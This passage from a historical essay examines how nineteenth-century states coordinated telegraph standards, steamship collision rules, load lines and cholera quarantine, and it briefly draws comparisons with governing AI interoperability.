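The choice of Morse's system is harder to explain by national power. The system came from the United States, which did not attend the conference or join the union. The German union had required the apparatus on its international lines since 1851, and Belgium, France and Prussia made it standard in their own agreements later in the decade. By 1865 any other choice would have meant retraining clerks and replacing equipment across much of the continent. Tworek and Müller use the term *network power* for the advantage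 a successful standard has because it lets its users work together. Prussia and Austria may have settled the choice in 1851, when the network was small and there were few other users to object.

Switzerland's influence did not come from its army either. Switzerland helped to get Austria invited and secured the bureau for Berne. Krasner's theory can explain this if power includes a central location, but then it is hard to say in advance which states are powerful.

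### Was 1865 early enough to prevent lock-in?

*Lock-in* occurs when people keep using a system because switching would be too difficult or expensive, even if they would prefer another. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) presents the Paris convention as a success for early action. In its account, twenty countries agreed on common standards while the telegraph was still expanding, before they were locked in to incompatible systems. The paper concludes that governments should agree on definitions and measurements for artificial intelligence while the technology is still young.

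The order of events does not fit this account well. Commercial telegraphs had existed since 1837, and incompatible national systems made border clerks necessary. The regional unions had been removing these differences since 1850. In Paris the delegates took 52 of the convention's 63 articles from earlier agreements, so the convention merged rulebooks that were already much alike.

The two regional unions avoided becoming rival blocs with different rules, partly because the western members planned for a merger. The Swiss had tried to organise a conference for all of Europe in 1854, but the German-speaking states would not attend. In 1855 the Swiss government therefore told its delegates to make the western union as easy as possible to harmonise with the German one. Others had reason to want this too, because some states belonged to both unions and traffic between the two brought in revenue.

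Faveri and colleagues have a stronger case if "early" means before most of the traffic arrived. The international telegrams handled by France's administration grew from about 152,000 in 1860 to 591,000 in 1871, an average of 13 per cent a year. But domestic telegrams, which the union did not regulate, grew by 24 per cent a year between 1860 and 1870, from 568,000 to just over 5 million. The Franco-Prussian War may have reduced the 1871 figure. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that the convention caused the growth.

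Early agreement can also lock members into a technology that becomes outdated. The Paris delegates required members to use Morse code and instruments, which ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference* describes as a rare case of the union specifying particular equipment. They put this requirement in the regulations, which later conferences could change without reopening the treaty. That choice probably did more to protect members from lock-in than the date of the agreement did.

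### Cables in wartime

In 1884, 27 countries signed a convention to protect undersea cables, which fishing boats could break by accident. One provision let boat owners claim compensation for nets they gave up to avoid damaging a cable. The next year, Nielsen boasted that the telegraph wire was the first object that international law protected beyond territorial waters.

The United States also signed the cable convention, although it had stayed out of the telegraph union. The convention did not regulate the prices or management of American companies, and it protected their property while placing little burden on anyone.

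In peacetime every signatory gained from intact cables, and hardly anyone had a reason to cut one on purpose. In wartime a navy could cut an enemy's cables to isolate it from its allies, colonies and suppliers. Keeping a promise to leave cables alone would have required cooperation between states that were already trying to destroy each other's ships. The governments made no such promise, and Article 15 of the convention left belligerents free to act as they wished.

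In the First World War Britain cut Germany's undersea cables. This did not break the 1884 convention, because the signatories had never promised to spare cables in wartime. Trust did collapse, however, and Faveri and colleagues see the episode as the failure of a system that had relied on it. Germany then sent some of its diplomatic messages over lines that Britain controlled. In 1917 British intelligence intercepted one of them, the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war.

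## Collision rules for steamships, adopted by copying

Two ships meeting on the open sea, like two telegraph offices on either side of a frontier, each had to know which rule the other would follow. Britain and France put a set of steering and lighting rules into force in 1863, and within about two years some thirty other states had accepted them, without a union, a conference or a general treaty. In *harmonisation by imitation*, as this is called here, one or two leading states write a rule and others adopt it at home without any common body.

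### Why steam needed a rule of the road

A sailing ship cannot head straight into the wind, which limits where it can turn, while a steamer can turn either way in any wind. Courts already recognised a rule that when two sailing ships met on opposite tacks, the one with the wind on its larboard (left) side gave way. *The rules of the road* (Irish Waterways History, 2019) includes a report from the time complaining that steamers had no settled rule. A House of Commons committee had suggested some regulations in 1831, but nobody adopted them, and accidents kept increasing.

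Two steamers heading straight for each other are safe if both turn right or both turn left. If they turn different ways, they stay on a collision course. Officers who chose at random would get it wrong half the time. This is an unusually pure coordination problem, since neither choice is more profitable for anyone. Even so, local rules differed. Kemp explains in *The Colregs and the Princess Alice* (2007) that ships kept to the port (left) side in the Mersey and to the starboard (right) side in the Thames.

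### A shared rule that caused collisions

In 1840 Trinity House, the English lighthouse authority, issued rules for the whole United Kingdom. Ships were to keep to the starboard side of rivers and narrow channels. In open water, two ships in danger of colliding were both to turn to starboard.

The rules first spread by imitation within Britain. In 1841 a minister, Henry Labouchere, told Parliament that government steamers and most of the steam trade already followed them, and that people he trusted had advised against legislation (Hansard). Even without legislation, courts held that a master who broke the 1840 rule was guilty of unseamanlike conduct, and they made him or the shipowner pay, according to the 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica. Parliament gave the rules the force of law in 1846. It also required a green light to starboard, a red one to port and a white one at the masthead.

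The open-water rule, known as the larboard helm rule, worked when two ships were on a collision course. It was dangerous when they would have passed safely, each with the other on its starboard side, but only one officer thought the gap too small and turned to starboard, across the path of the other ship. If each officer independently sees a danger with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one of them turns is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This chance is highest, at one half, when *p* is one half, which is when the danger is hardest to judge. A rule that tells one ship to give way and the other to hold its course depends much less on the two officers agreeing.

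The rules of 1863 therefore kept the double turn only for steamers meeting end-on. The Board of Trade, the British ministry responsible for shipping, at first proposed no rule for steamers on crossing courses. Andy du Port, writing in *Yachting Monthly*, suggests that officials thought having no rule was better than keeping the old one. The next year, at France's request, they added a rule that a ship on a crossing course must give way to another on its starboard side.

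The drafters also left out the rule for narrow channels, which had worked well. In 1876 an official committee recommended bringing it back, but Britain did not do so until 1880. On 3 September 1878 the collier *Bywell Castle* struck the excursion steamer *Princess Alice* on a bend in the Thames, and around 600 people died. The collier had turned to starboard and the excursion steamer to port. Kemp suggests the *Princess Alice*'s captain may have remembered a rhyme by Thomas Gray, a Board of Trade official: "Green to green or red to red, / Perfect safety, go ahead." The captain died, so nobody knows why he turned to port or whether the missing rule would have changed his decision.

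Kemp adds that even today there is almost no way to test a steering rule before ships start using it. That is a weakness of imitation, because states that copy a code early also copy its undiscovered mistakes.

### How a British statute reached foreign ships

British law could not bind foreign ships on the high seas. In *The Zollverein* (1856), a British court decided that a foreign shipowner could not complain that a British ship had broken the British rules there, because those rules did not bind the foreigner.

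An act of 1862 offered a way round this. The new rules applied to all ships in British waters, and to British and French ships everywhere. If another government showed it was willing, the Queen could issue an order extending the rules to its ships on the high seas. British courts would then treat those ships as British in cases about the rules.

*The Scotia*, a US Supreme Court judgment, lists 33 states, including Britain, that had adopted the rules by the end of 1864. Twenty-seven of the other 32 did so in 1863. *Mr. Bayard to Mr. Phelps*, an invitation that the American secretary of state, Bayard, sent to London in 1888, gives the number as 34. Both totals slightly overstate how widely the rules had spread, since seven of the states on the court's list were German and soon became part of a single empire. But the list also includes Brazil, Haiti, Hawaii, Morocco, Russia and Turkey, and it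 covers almost every state with ships on the Atlantic.

Consent could be very informal. The US Congress passed almost identical rules in April 1864, and the British government treated this as a sign of US consent.

Other countries could adopt the rules with little difficulty. Their captains already had to follow them in British waters on the way to Liverpool, and each new adopter made it more likely that the next ship they met would follow them too. Governments gave up little sovereignty, because they joined no organisation and did not agree to let anyone outvote them.

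### A white light in mid-Atlantic

The British arrangement left open which law an American court should apply. Near midnight on 8 April 1867, the crew of the British steamer *Scotia*, in the mid-Atlantic on its way to New York, saw a white light low over the water. Under the rules, a steamer carried a white light at the masthead, visible for five miles, and coloured sidelights, visible for two. Sailing ships could carry only the sidelights. The officer on deck concluded that the light belonged to a steamer too far away for its sidelights to show. In fact it hung about four feet above the deck of an American sailing ship, the *Berkshire*, which was much closer. The *Berkshire* turned across the *Scotia*'s bow, and the collision sank the *Berkshire* and its cargo.

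When the *Berkshire*'s owners sued, their lawyer, J. C. Carter, argued that similar national laws do not create a law of the sea, however many states pass them. He asked how many nations had to join, and who would tell "the unlettered mariner" when enough had. He also said that sailing ships often went without coloured lights away from the coast. This claim helped his clients, but if it was true, many crews were ignoring rules their governments had adopted.

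The Supreme Court ruled against the owners in its December 1871 term. It held that the commercial nations can change the law of the sea by common consent, though no single nation can, and that more than thirty had accepted these rules as binding. It never told Carter how many nations were enough, and did not need to, because it also found that the *Scotia* had done nothing wrong under the older maritime law.

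The judgment shows how national courts could enforce a copied rule without an international body. The *Berkshire*'s owners could recover nothing for their lost ship, which gave other owners a reason to check their lights.

### The Washington conference of 1889

Britain first revised the code much as it had introduced it. A British commission began work on new rules in 1877, and the government sent the draft to the other maritime states. The rules took effect on 1 September 1880, after sixteen states had approved them.

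Revising a steering rule can be riskier than introducing one, because ships following the old version will meet ships following the new one. If four fifths of ships have switched and ships meet at random, 32 per cent of meetings (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) are between ships using different versions. Only some of these meetings are dangerous, since most of the rules stay the same, but it is still safest for everyone to switch on the same day.

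By 1888 steamers were faster and more numerous, and the American government thought the fog signals were no longer adequate, so it invited the maritime states to a conference in Washington. Bayard's letter of invitation gave each state one vote and ruled out any discussion of trade regulation. The American programme had thirteen parts, and Hansard's *The International Maritime Conference* records that Britain had still not agreed to a final version in July 1889.

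Delegates from 21 countries met from 16 October to 31 December, according to Niblack's *Summary of Data on Safety of Life at Sea and Lifesaving*. China, Japan and Hawaii took part alongside European and American states. Many of the delegates had first-hand experience of the sea or maritime law. The British delegation named in Hansard included three admirals, a lawyer and Thomas Gray, who had written the rhyme.

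The conference revised the collision rules and agreed on several related measures. After a collision, each master was to stay until he knew that the other ship needed no more help, and to give his ship's name and port. The delegates also drew up common signals for rescuers on shore. Bayard had reported that people on foreign ships stranded off the American coast had died because they misunderstood the rescuers' methods. The conference also approved the principle of a British act of 1888 on lifeboats and lifebelts, which cost shipowners money, and recommended that governments apply it.

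National adoption took much longer than in 1863. According to Hansard, the president of the Board of Trade told Parliament in February 1892 that he was still in communication with foreign governments about the rule of the road, the signal code and the load line. The revised rules took effect in 1897, more than seven years after the conference. They required steamers to signal turns by whistle, which had been voluntary since 1880. The conference had given more states a say in the text, but each government still had to put it into effect at home.

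Britain kept using the 1862 method after the conference. A twentieth-century order, the Privy Council's *Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea and as to Signals of Distress*, applies the rules to the ships of countries that had shown they were willing to have them applied. It covers Chinese ships only if they are of a foreign type.

### Why there was no permanent commission

The last item on the programme was a permanent international maritime commission. The conference decided that it was not expedient "for the present" to set one up. The Danish delegate disagreed. According to Parry's *History of the Inception of the I. H. B*, Denmark had already concluded that a commission was necessary and practical to establish.

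*Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, published by IMO, the body that now does this work, attributes the 1889 decision against a commission to the shipping industry's suspicion of any attempt to control it, though it admits that the conference never stated this reason. The Nautical Institute's *The IMO* cites national protectionism. Later events make both explanations plausible. Governments agreed to create a maritime organisation in 1948, but it took ten years for enough of them to join, and several warned that they might leave if it went beyond technical matters into commercial ones. The delegates in 1889 may also simply have doubted that they needed a commission, since states had shared collision rules for 26 years without one.

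Niblack, who directed the International Hydrographic Bureau in the 1920s, regretted the decision. He found about 26 systems of buoys in use around the world, and about as many for storm warnings. The Washington conference had proposed a uniform system of buoys, but a conference in St Petersburg changed the proposals in 1912. Three countries then adopted the changed version, which added to the confusion. Copying produces a common rule only if everyone copies the same one, and buoys had no obvious model like the one Britain had supplied for collisions.

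### Load lines and the gain from cheating

A load line is a mark on a ship's hull showing how deep it may safely sit in the water. An owner can earn more freight by ignoring a load line, whereas an officer who ignores a steering rule endangers his own ship. Suppose overloading brings in an extra £100 on a voyage and adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of losing a ship worth £10,000. The expected loss is £150, so an uninsured owner would not overload. An owner whose insurance covers 90 per cent of the loss bears only £15 of that and gains £85 on average, while the crew bears the danger. An owner who obeys the rule also has to compete with others who overload, which makes this a cooperation problem.

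A British royal commission recommended an international conference on load lines in 1887. Load lines were on the programme of the Washington conference, but the only results were national rules. Britain had statutory rules from 1890, according to a 1929 news report, *Loadline of Ships*. Other countries followed, though the United States was slow. In Marine Review (1916), the American secretary of commerce called it intolerable that his was the only maritime nation without such rules. Governments did not sign an international convention until 5 July 1930, as Marine Review (1931) reported.

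The gain from cheating was probably not the only cause of the delay. A safe load depends on the type of ship, the season and the route, so load rules were harder to write than a collision rule such as "turn to starboard". Britain was preparing for a load-line conference in 1913, and the First World War began the next year. National rules had spread before the convention, so imitation could work even for a costly duty, though much more slowly.

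Nobody could check a ship's lights in the middle of the ocean the way they could check its load line in port, where anyone on the quay could see whether the mark was under water. Around 1900 the president of the Board of Trade told colonial leaders that officials watched closely for overloaded foreign ships, and that very few overloaded ones left British ports.

### Did the rules reduce collisions?

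The available evidence is not enough to tell whether the common rules reduced collisions. In April 1889, 26 years after the rules came into force, a British MP complained in Parliament (Hansard) of the "disastrous frequency" of collisions in the past year. But traffic had grown so much that this does not prove the rules had failed. The number of pairs of ships that could collide rises roughly with the square of the number of ships, so 100 ships make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900. If the number of ships doubled and collisions only doubled too, the risk for each pair would have fallen by about half.

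A proper test of the steering rules would compare collision rates, relative to traffic, before and after 1863, and separate the rules' effect from that of better lights and faster ships. Neither Bayard nor Kemp gives these rates. But Kemp argues that the rule for steamers meeting end-on, which survived from the 1840s, contributed to many collisions over the next hundred years.

Harley notes in *The Collision Regulations 1972* that the code's rules stayed in almost the same order until that year. But long use is weak evidence of safety, because lock-in can keep even a poor steering rule in use.

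## Sanitary conferences and the danger of cholera

Governments held eleven international sanitary conferences between 1851 and 1903 to find ways to keep out epidemics without blocking trade. Cholera was their main subject. A rule against cholera could be very expensive for one country's shipowners while protecting the inhabitants of another, whereas a common steering rule made every ship safer and cost its owner almost nothing.

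### Joint precaution

A problem of *joint precaution* arises when each state's safety depends on what other states do, but the burden of the precautions falls unequally among them. Suppose one infected ship heads for each of ten ports, and each port has a 95 per cent chance of catching its ship. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that cholera gets ashore somewhere. If one port stops checking, cholera is certain to get ashore there, and the other nine must then guard against infection from that port as well as from the original source.

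All ten might therefore want a common rule, but they will disagree about what it should be. Suppose state A sends 1,000 ships a year along an infected route and state B sends 100. Each day of delay costs £50 a ship. A ten-day quarantine lowers the yearly risk of an epidemic by 10 percentage points in both countries, and an epidemic would cost either of them £2 million. The quarantine is therefore worth £200,000 a year to each state, but it costs A £500,000 and B £50,000, so B wants it and A refuses.

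A two-day inspection might lower the risk by only 6 points, which is worth £120,000. It costs A £100,000 and B £10,000, so both gain, though B still prefers the longer quarantine. These invented states disagree about which measure to adopt even though they agree completely about how the disease spreads. Doubt about the science makes agreement harder still. If A's doctors think the inspection lowers the risk by just 2 points, A values it at £40,000 and rejects it too.

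### Quarantine and the dispute over cholera's cause

Quarantine meant holding ships, passengers and goods from an infected place until the danger seemed to have passed. Mediterranean ports had developed the system against plague and later applied it to other diseases. Detention times varied, and officials could not show whether a disease spread through touch or objects. *Pandemics and the politics of difference* (Huber, 2020) quotes a man detained at Malta in the early 1850s who called the system "the Moloch of Quarantine", after the god to whom people sacrificed children.

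Cholera spread widely beyond India for the first time between 1817 and 1824, and a second epidemic struck Europe and North America severely in the 1830s. The disease causes such violent diarrhoea that an untreated patient can die of dehydration within a day. The microbe responsible lives mainly in water contaminated with faeces. The London doctor John Snow argued from 1849 that people caught cholera by drinking such water, but he persuaded few of his colleagues.

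Most doctors took one of two other positions. *Contagionists* believed that people carried cholera from place to place, and pointed out that it advanced along roads and shipping routes. Their opponents blamed local conditions, especially *miasma*, the foul air they thought rose from filth and rotting matter. They noted that doctors and nurses who handled patients often stayed well, and that the disease spread past lines of soldiers posted to stop it. Both sides were partly right, since travellers carry the microbe, but it causes a large epidemic only where sewage gets into the drinking water.

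The dispute over what caused cholera affected trade. A port could reasonably detain travellers if they brought the disease, but if local filth caused it, quarantine wasted money that a city should spend on drains. Britain, which had the most ships that could be detained, pressed hard for the local-filth explanation.

### Four attempts without a lasting agreement

Twelve states met in Paris in July 1851. According to Norman Howard-Jones, who wrote a history of the conferences for the World Health Organization in 1975, each state sent a doctor and a diplomat, who voted separately, so their votes could cancel out. The delegates met for almost six months and spent much of that time on speeches about the causes of disease. They produced a convention and 137 articles of regulations covering plague, yellow fever and cholera. Only France, Portugal and Sardinia ratified the convention, and Portugal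 and Sardinia later withdrew.

Contemporaries still thought the meeting important. *The Rise and Progress of International Hygiene*, a work from the period, reports the French doctor Adrien Proust's opinion that governments had never before acted together on quarantine.

The organisers of the second Paris conference, in 1859, invited only diplomats, to avoid another long scientific debate. The diplomats shortened the 1851 text, but their version never took effect. The war between France and Austria, which began soon after the conference opened, probably made agreement harder. The doctors' quarrels were evidently not the only obstacle, since governments failed to agree even when the doctors were absent.

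The next conference followed a cholera outbreak in 1865 that killed around 15,000 pilgrims to Mecca. Survivors carried the disease to Egypt, and from there it crossed the Mediterranean. Pilgrims had once travelled by caravan or sailing boat, so slowly that the journey served as what Huber calls a "natural quarantine". Cholera symptoms usually appear within five days of infection, but a steamship making ten knots covers the 650 nautical miles from Jeddah, the port for Mecca, to Suez in 65 hours. A passenger infected on the last day ashore could therefore land in Egypt before feeling ill.

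France proposed a conference at Constantinople, which met in 1866 and went much further on the science. Its members concluded that cholera came from India and that people spread it as they travelled. One of its reports described the disease as "profiting, like man, from the modern discoveries" and spreading at the speed of steamships and railways. The conference recommended stopping cholera around the Red Sea, before it reached the Mediterranean, but it did not produce a treaty.

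Delegates at the 1874 Vienna conference confirmed that people transmitted cholera. They rejected quarantine on land as useless, because nobody could seal a frontier against railways. At sea, most preferred to inspect arriving ships and isolate only the sick, while a minority, mainly from southern Europe, wanted to keep quarantine. The conference drafted rules for both systems and let each government choose. It also proposed a permanent commission in Vienna to study epidemics, but governments did not set it up, and no convention followed.

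### The American plan of 1881

The United States worried most about yellow fever, which had killed thousands of people in the Mississippi valley in 1878. Ships traditionally carried a *bill of health*, a certificate from the port of departure describing health conditions there. A port that admitted to an epidemic lost trade, so its officials had a reason to certify that all was well. An American law of 1879 required ships bound for the United States to also obtain a bill from the American consul.

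A consul could sign a document but had no right to search a foreign ship in a foreign harbour. In 1881 the American government invited other states to Washington to ask for that right. Under its plan, the country of destination would inspect a ship before it sailed, and governments would tell one another promptly about outbreaks. Inspection at the port of departure could have spared ships a long detention on arrival, since officials at the receiving port would no longer depend on the word of officials there.

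Other governments objected to foreign officials inspecting ships in their harbours. They preferred to have the port's own health officers issue the certificates, with the consul at most attending the inspection. That protected sovereignty, but it left certification to the people with the strongest reason to falsify it. The conference also proposed offices at Vienna and Havana to collect and pass on disease reports. Many of the delegates were diplomats already posted to Washington, with little authority to commit their governments, and nothing came of either scheme.

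Even an honest certificate might not have stopped yellow fever, because an inspector could have found every sailor healthy while mosquitoes bred in the ship's water casks. Carlos Finlay, a Cuban doctor who represented Spain at the 1881 conference, suggested there that the disease needed an independent agent to carry it from one person to another. Later that year he proposed that the agent was a mosquito, and American army doctors confirmed his theory in 1900.

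### Rome, Venice and the canal

In 1883 the German bacteriologist Robert Koch went to Egypt to study cholera, then continued to Calcutta, where he isolated the microbe that causes it. He announced his findings in early 1884 and attended the next conference, in Rome in 1885, as a German delegate. If not knowing the cause of cholera had been the only obstacle to agreement, the delegates should have been able to agree at Rome.

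By then most of the argument concerned the Suez Canal, which had opened in 1869 and shortened the voyage between India and Europe by thousands of miles. About three quarters of the ships using it in the 1880s were British, and Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882. British delegates wanted ships sailing directly from India to Britain to pass through without inspection. They argued that nobody would land in Egypt and that British ports could deal with any sickness on arrival. Other governments feared that some of these ships would call at Mediterranean ports, or that captains would conceal cases on board.

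Although France and Germany were still bitter about the war of 1870–71, they worked together at the Rome conference to "force England to reckon with Europe a little more", in a phrase Huber quotes. Britain withdrew from the debates. The conference adjourned and never resumed.

Britain and Austria-Hungary then negotiated a compromise and brought it to a conference at Venice in January 1892, much as Prussia and the Netherlands had prepared the Rhine settlement of 1831. The conference dealt only with cholera, and mainly with pilgrims and ships travelling west through the canal. It left aside plague, yellow fever and most of the world's ports. It produced the first sanitary convention to come into force among the main powers.

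The Venice convention sorted ships by whether, and how recently, they had had cholera aboard. A ship without cholera went through freely. A ship was *suspect* if it had had a case aboard but no new one for seven days, and *infected* if it had had a new case more recently. A suspect ship could pass "in quarantine" if it had a doctor and a disinfecting stove (a steam chamber for clothes and bedding). Passengers or crew who needed checks went to Moses' Wells, a station about six miles from Suez with room for fifty people.

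A ship passing through the canal in quarantine could not land anyone in Egypt, and soldiers patrolled the banks to enforce this. The pilots and guards who had to go aboard moved to a floating quarantine station when they left the ship. The ship also sent a telegram to every port on its route, and any of them could refuse to let it land. The Austrian delegate called the telegram a "prophylactic measure", and it did help prevent disease, because it gave ports time to prepare. The compromise resembled the two-day inspection that both invented states could accept. Britain submitted to some control, and other governments gave up the long delays they had wanted.

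Four more conventions followed:

| Convention | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Dresden, 1893 | Reports of cholera outbreaks, and limits on the restrictions that other states could impose in response |
| Paris, 1894 | The pilgrimage to Mecca and shipping in the Persian Gulf |
| Venice, 1897 | Plague, after an outbreak in Bombay |
| Paris, 1903 | A single text to replace the earlier conventions |

The two halves of the Dresden convention depended on each other. Suppose a government will lose £300,000 in trade if it reports an outbreak. If it conceals the outbreak, it has a 60 per cent chance of escaping notice, but loses £500,000 if others find out. Concealment costs £200,000 on average (0.4 × £500,000), which is less than the cost of reporting, so the government says nothing. If a treaty limits what its neighbours may do and so cuts the cost of reporting to £100,000, reporting becomes cheaper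 than concealment. The limits gave governments a reason to supply the information that the Washington conference had failed to obtain.

*Early International Health Efforts* notes that the 1903 conference also agreed to create a permanent international health bureau. The telegraph union had set up its office more than three decades earlier.

### Did agreement have to wait for the science?

The economist Richard Cooper made the best-known case that international cooperation on disease depended on scientific agreement, in a 1980s essay on what public health could teach governments about economic policy. In his account, nations in 1851 all wanted fewer epidemics at the lowest cost to trade, but they could not agree on how to achieve this until they shared a theory of how disease spread. Reinsch had expected uniform health measures to come about in much the same way. Modern expert bodies such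 as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI are based on a similar hope.

The order of events supports Cooper at first sight. Seven years of bacteriology after 1885 brought most doctors round to Koch's view, and governments signed four conventions in the next five years. But "consensus" can refer to several different findings, and they came at different times:

| What governments needed to know | When most delegates or doctors accepted it | What followed |
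|---|---|---|
| Travellers spread cholera | 1866 and 1874 | No convention for 18 years after Vienna |
| A particular microbe causes it | Between 1884 and the early 1890s | Failure in 1885, agreement in 1892 |
| Rat fleas carry plague | After 1900 | A plague convention already signed in 1897 |

The first finding mattered most for deciding whether to control ships at all, and governments knew of it a generation before they agreed on a treaty. The last row is even harder to reconcile with Cooper's argument. Researchers had identified the plague microbe in 1894, but by 1897 they had not yet shown how it reached people. Governments signed a convention that year anyway because the outbreak in Bombay frightened them. They had to add measures against rats in 1903.

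The science of cholera was also not fully settled when the delegates met at Venice. British officials in India had rejected Koch's conclusions, and a committee of eminent doctors in London had supported them. In October 1892, nine months after the convention, the Munich hygienist Max von Pettenkofer drank a culture of cholera microbes to try to show that they could not cause an epidemic without the right local conditions. He suffered only diarrhoea. Pettenkofer was in a minority by then, but governments had clearly adopted the convention before everyone agreed on the science.

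British interests explain some of the delay directly. Koch did his decisive work in Calcutta under British rule, so Huber goes too far in claiming that Britain prevented bacteriological research in India altogether to defend its position. British policy was also less consistent than Huber suggests. At home, port officials isolated cholera patients and kept track of the passengers who had travelled with them, which makes little sense if people cannot spread the disease. Theories that made quarantine look useless were convenient for a shipping power, but Britain had a reason to object to stopping its ships at Suez even if it accepted that cholera travelled.

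The historian Mark Harrison, in *Disease, diplomacy and international commerce* (2006), traces the conferences to the decades before 1851. Governments had long suspected one another of using quarantine to damage a rival's trade, and merchants complained about rules that differed from port to port. After 1815, diplomats also wanted to settle such quarrels by common agreement to avoid another European war. In Harrison's account, these commercial and diplomatic concerns led governments to negotiate before anyone understood cholera.

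His argument explains why they met in 1851 better than why they agreed in 1892, because commercial interests had been pressing for easier rules all along. By 1892 the question was narrower. The delegates in 1851 had tried to write rules for three diseases and every Mediterranean port, while those at Venice dealt only with cholera and the Suez Canal, after the two governments that disagreed most had settled the main terms.

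Science helped make this bargain possible, though in a more practical way than Cooper suggests. Once doctors knew how soon the disease appeared and what carried the microbe, they could provide the same protection with less disruption, replacing weeks of detention with a few days of observation and disinfecting bedding and dirty clothes instead of whole cargoes. In the example with A and B, research can change a government's estimate of the danger, but it can also make a two-day inspection possible where only a ten-day quarantine existed before. Governments can agree on the shorter inspection without convincing the sceptics, who will accept a precaution they think useless if it causes little enough disruption and ends a quarrel.

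Agreement on the facts was not enough to produce a convention in 1874, yet governments signed one in 1897 with an important fact still missing. This does not show that science was irrelevant. Without Koch, a narrow agreement might have taken longer or imposed worse rules.

### The councils at Constantinople and Alexandria

The conferences wrote recommendations for the whole of Europe, but they expected much of the work to happen in the Ottoman Empire. Two health councils there ran quarantines from day to day, which no conference could do.

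Sultan Mahmud II founded the council at Constantinople in 1838. Old treaties known as the *capitulations* put foreigners in the empire largely outside the authority of its courts and officials, so an Ottoman officer could not easily detain a French or British ship without the consent of the ship's government. To obtain that consent, the sultan gave foreign representatives seats on the council, and they soon held 13 of the 21. The council made quarantine rules, sent health officers to the ports and charged ships for their services.

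In 1831, Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt for the sultan, asked the foreign consuls at Alexandria for help with quarantine. This arrangement grew into the Sanitary, Maritime and Quarantine Board of Egypt, which supervised ports and quarantine stations and later applied the rules for the Suez Canal.

Both councils had more power over daily events than the bureau of any technical union. Like the European Commission of the Danube, they allowed foreign governments to exercise power on another state's territory. The Venice conference of 1892 cut the number of Egyptian members at Alexandria from nine to four, which gave the foreign delegates a secure majority. The continental powers wanted this because they expected the Egyptian members to vote with Britain, whose army occupied the country, just as governments later expected colonies to vote with their empires in the radio union.

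Ottoman, Egyptian and Persian delegates attended the conferences, but the Europeans seldom treated them as equals. At Constantinople in 1866, the Persian diplomat Mirza Malkom Khan apologised for having trouble following the Europeans' reasoning. He said he came from the centre of Asia and hoped for a leniency that "would moreover only heighten your superiority". The Ottoman delegate at Paris in 1894 sat silent throughout the conference. He told his British colleague afterwards that he had been boiling inside at its attempts to legislate on Turkey's internal affairs.

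The Ottoman government was partly a victim of these arrangements, but as Huber points out, it also had its own reasons to fear cholera from India, and it did much to put the international measures into practice. Before reaching Mecca, pilgrims from the south stopped at Kamaran, an Ottoman quarantine island in the Red Sea that helped protect the holy cities. Many of those returning north had to stop at al-Tur, on the Egyptian side, where quarantine mainly protected Egypt and Europe.

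### Pilgrims in quarantine

The Egyptian board opened the station at al-Tur in 1877. Pilgrims came ashore, undressed, washed and put on sterilised shirts while the staff disinfected their clothes and luggage. Officials then sorted the healthy from the sick. During an epidemic, a train took the pilgrims on to guarded sections behind wire fences three metres high, with at least one empty section between any two in use. Each section had a hundred six-person tents.

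Pilgrims had to stay in quarantine for at least fifteen days after the last case of cholera in their section. If someone fell ill on the fourteenth day, the count began again, and 600 people could be held for 29 days or more. Many pilgrims had other kinds of diarrhoea, and the laboratory could not test them all. Armand Ruffer, the board's president, wrote in 1900 that he was astonished at the ease with which "gentlemen sitting comfortably in Venice and elsewhere" ordered the disinfection of thousands of people.

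The station had planned for up to 6,000 pilgrims. In 1893 it held more than 12,000, with five more ships on the way, and its director asked for help. A British consul boasted that it could process over 100 pilgrims an hour. At that rate, processing 12,000 people would have taken about 120 hours, or five days without a break.

Official reports and pilgrims' accounts of the station differ sharply. Ruffer praised the running water, the telephone and the railway, and mentioned a café that sold "a few little luxuries". The pilgrims complained of brackish water, bad food and too few tents. Mohammad Sadiq, an Egyptian traveller, found a decaying corpse in one of the tents. In 1877 the Egyptian army had to put down a revolt against the camp's supervisors. Mohammad Hosayn Farahani, a Persian, objected to the high fees and added that people could easily get round the rules, which casts doubt on how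 well the station protected anyone.

The Egyptian government paid for the equipment, and the pilgrims also paid fees. European governments got much of the protection at little cost. Ruffer said openly that the arrangement suited them because the pilgrims were "so to speak, in our power" and "time is of little object".

There was a medical case for watching pilgrims closely, because thousands had died in 1865 and pilgrims travelled in crowded ships from many places at once. But the rules did not follow the danger consistently. The conferences exempted warships, although soldiers and sailors lived at close quarters and caught cholera too. On ordinary steamers, officials mostly reserved medical checks and quarantine for the crew and third-class passengers. Rules based only on risk would have depended on where people had been and whether anyone near them was ill, but these also depended on whose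 delay would be expensive or politically awkward. The example of A and B includes only the cost of delay to shipowners, and the conferences left out the pilgrims' time in much the same way.

### What happened to the epidemics

Cholera largely disappeared from western Europe after 1900, but the conventions were not necessarily the cause. In the same decades, cities built sewers and filtered their water, and doctors learned to identify cases in the laboratory.

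In the late summer of 1892, months after the Venice conference, cholera killed about 8,600 people in Hamburg. The historian Richard Evans describes how the city drew its water unfiltered from the Elbe, while neighbouring Altona filtered water from the same river and suffered far less. The infection had come through Russia, so even perfect inspections at Suez would not have stopped it. The epidemic prompted governments to meet at Dresden the next year and deal with traffic inside Europe.

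Britain's experience also suggests that clean water protected against cholera. Britain resisted quarantine more stubbornly than any other major power, yet it had no large cholera epidemic after 1866. Inspection at its ports probably helped, but without clean water a few missed cases could have started a major outbreak.

The controls on pilgrims may have done more, because they covered a route by which cholera had reached Europe in 1865. No later pilgrimage caused a European epidemic on that scale, but cholera killed more than 30,000 people in Egypt in 1902, despite the station at al-Tur. Measuring the station's effect would require knowing how many infected pilgrims it detected and how many it missed. It could not have detected them all, because some people carry the microbe without falling ill. In 1905 a doctor at al-Tur found an unusual strain in the bodies of pilgrims who had shown no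 sign of cholera. That strain, named El Tor after the station, has caused the epidemic that began in Indonesia in 1961 and still continues.

Huber describes the conferences' aim as keeping cholera from spreading while protecting trade and imperial traffic. They never set out to eradicate the disease, and Britain blocked serious intervention in India, where the epidemics began. Judged by their narrower aim, the conventions achieved something, since large steamers could now cross Egypt without waiting in quarantine if their captains were honest about who was ill.

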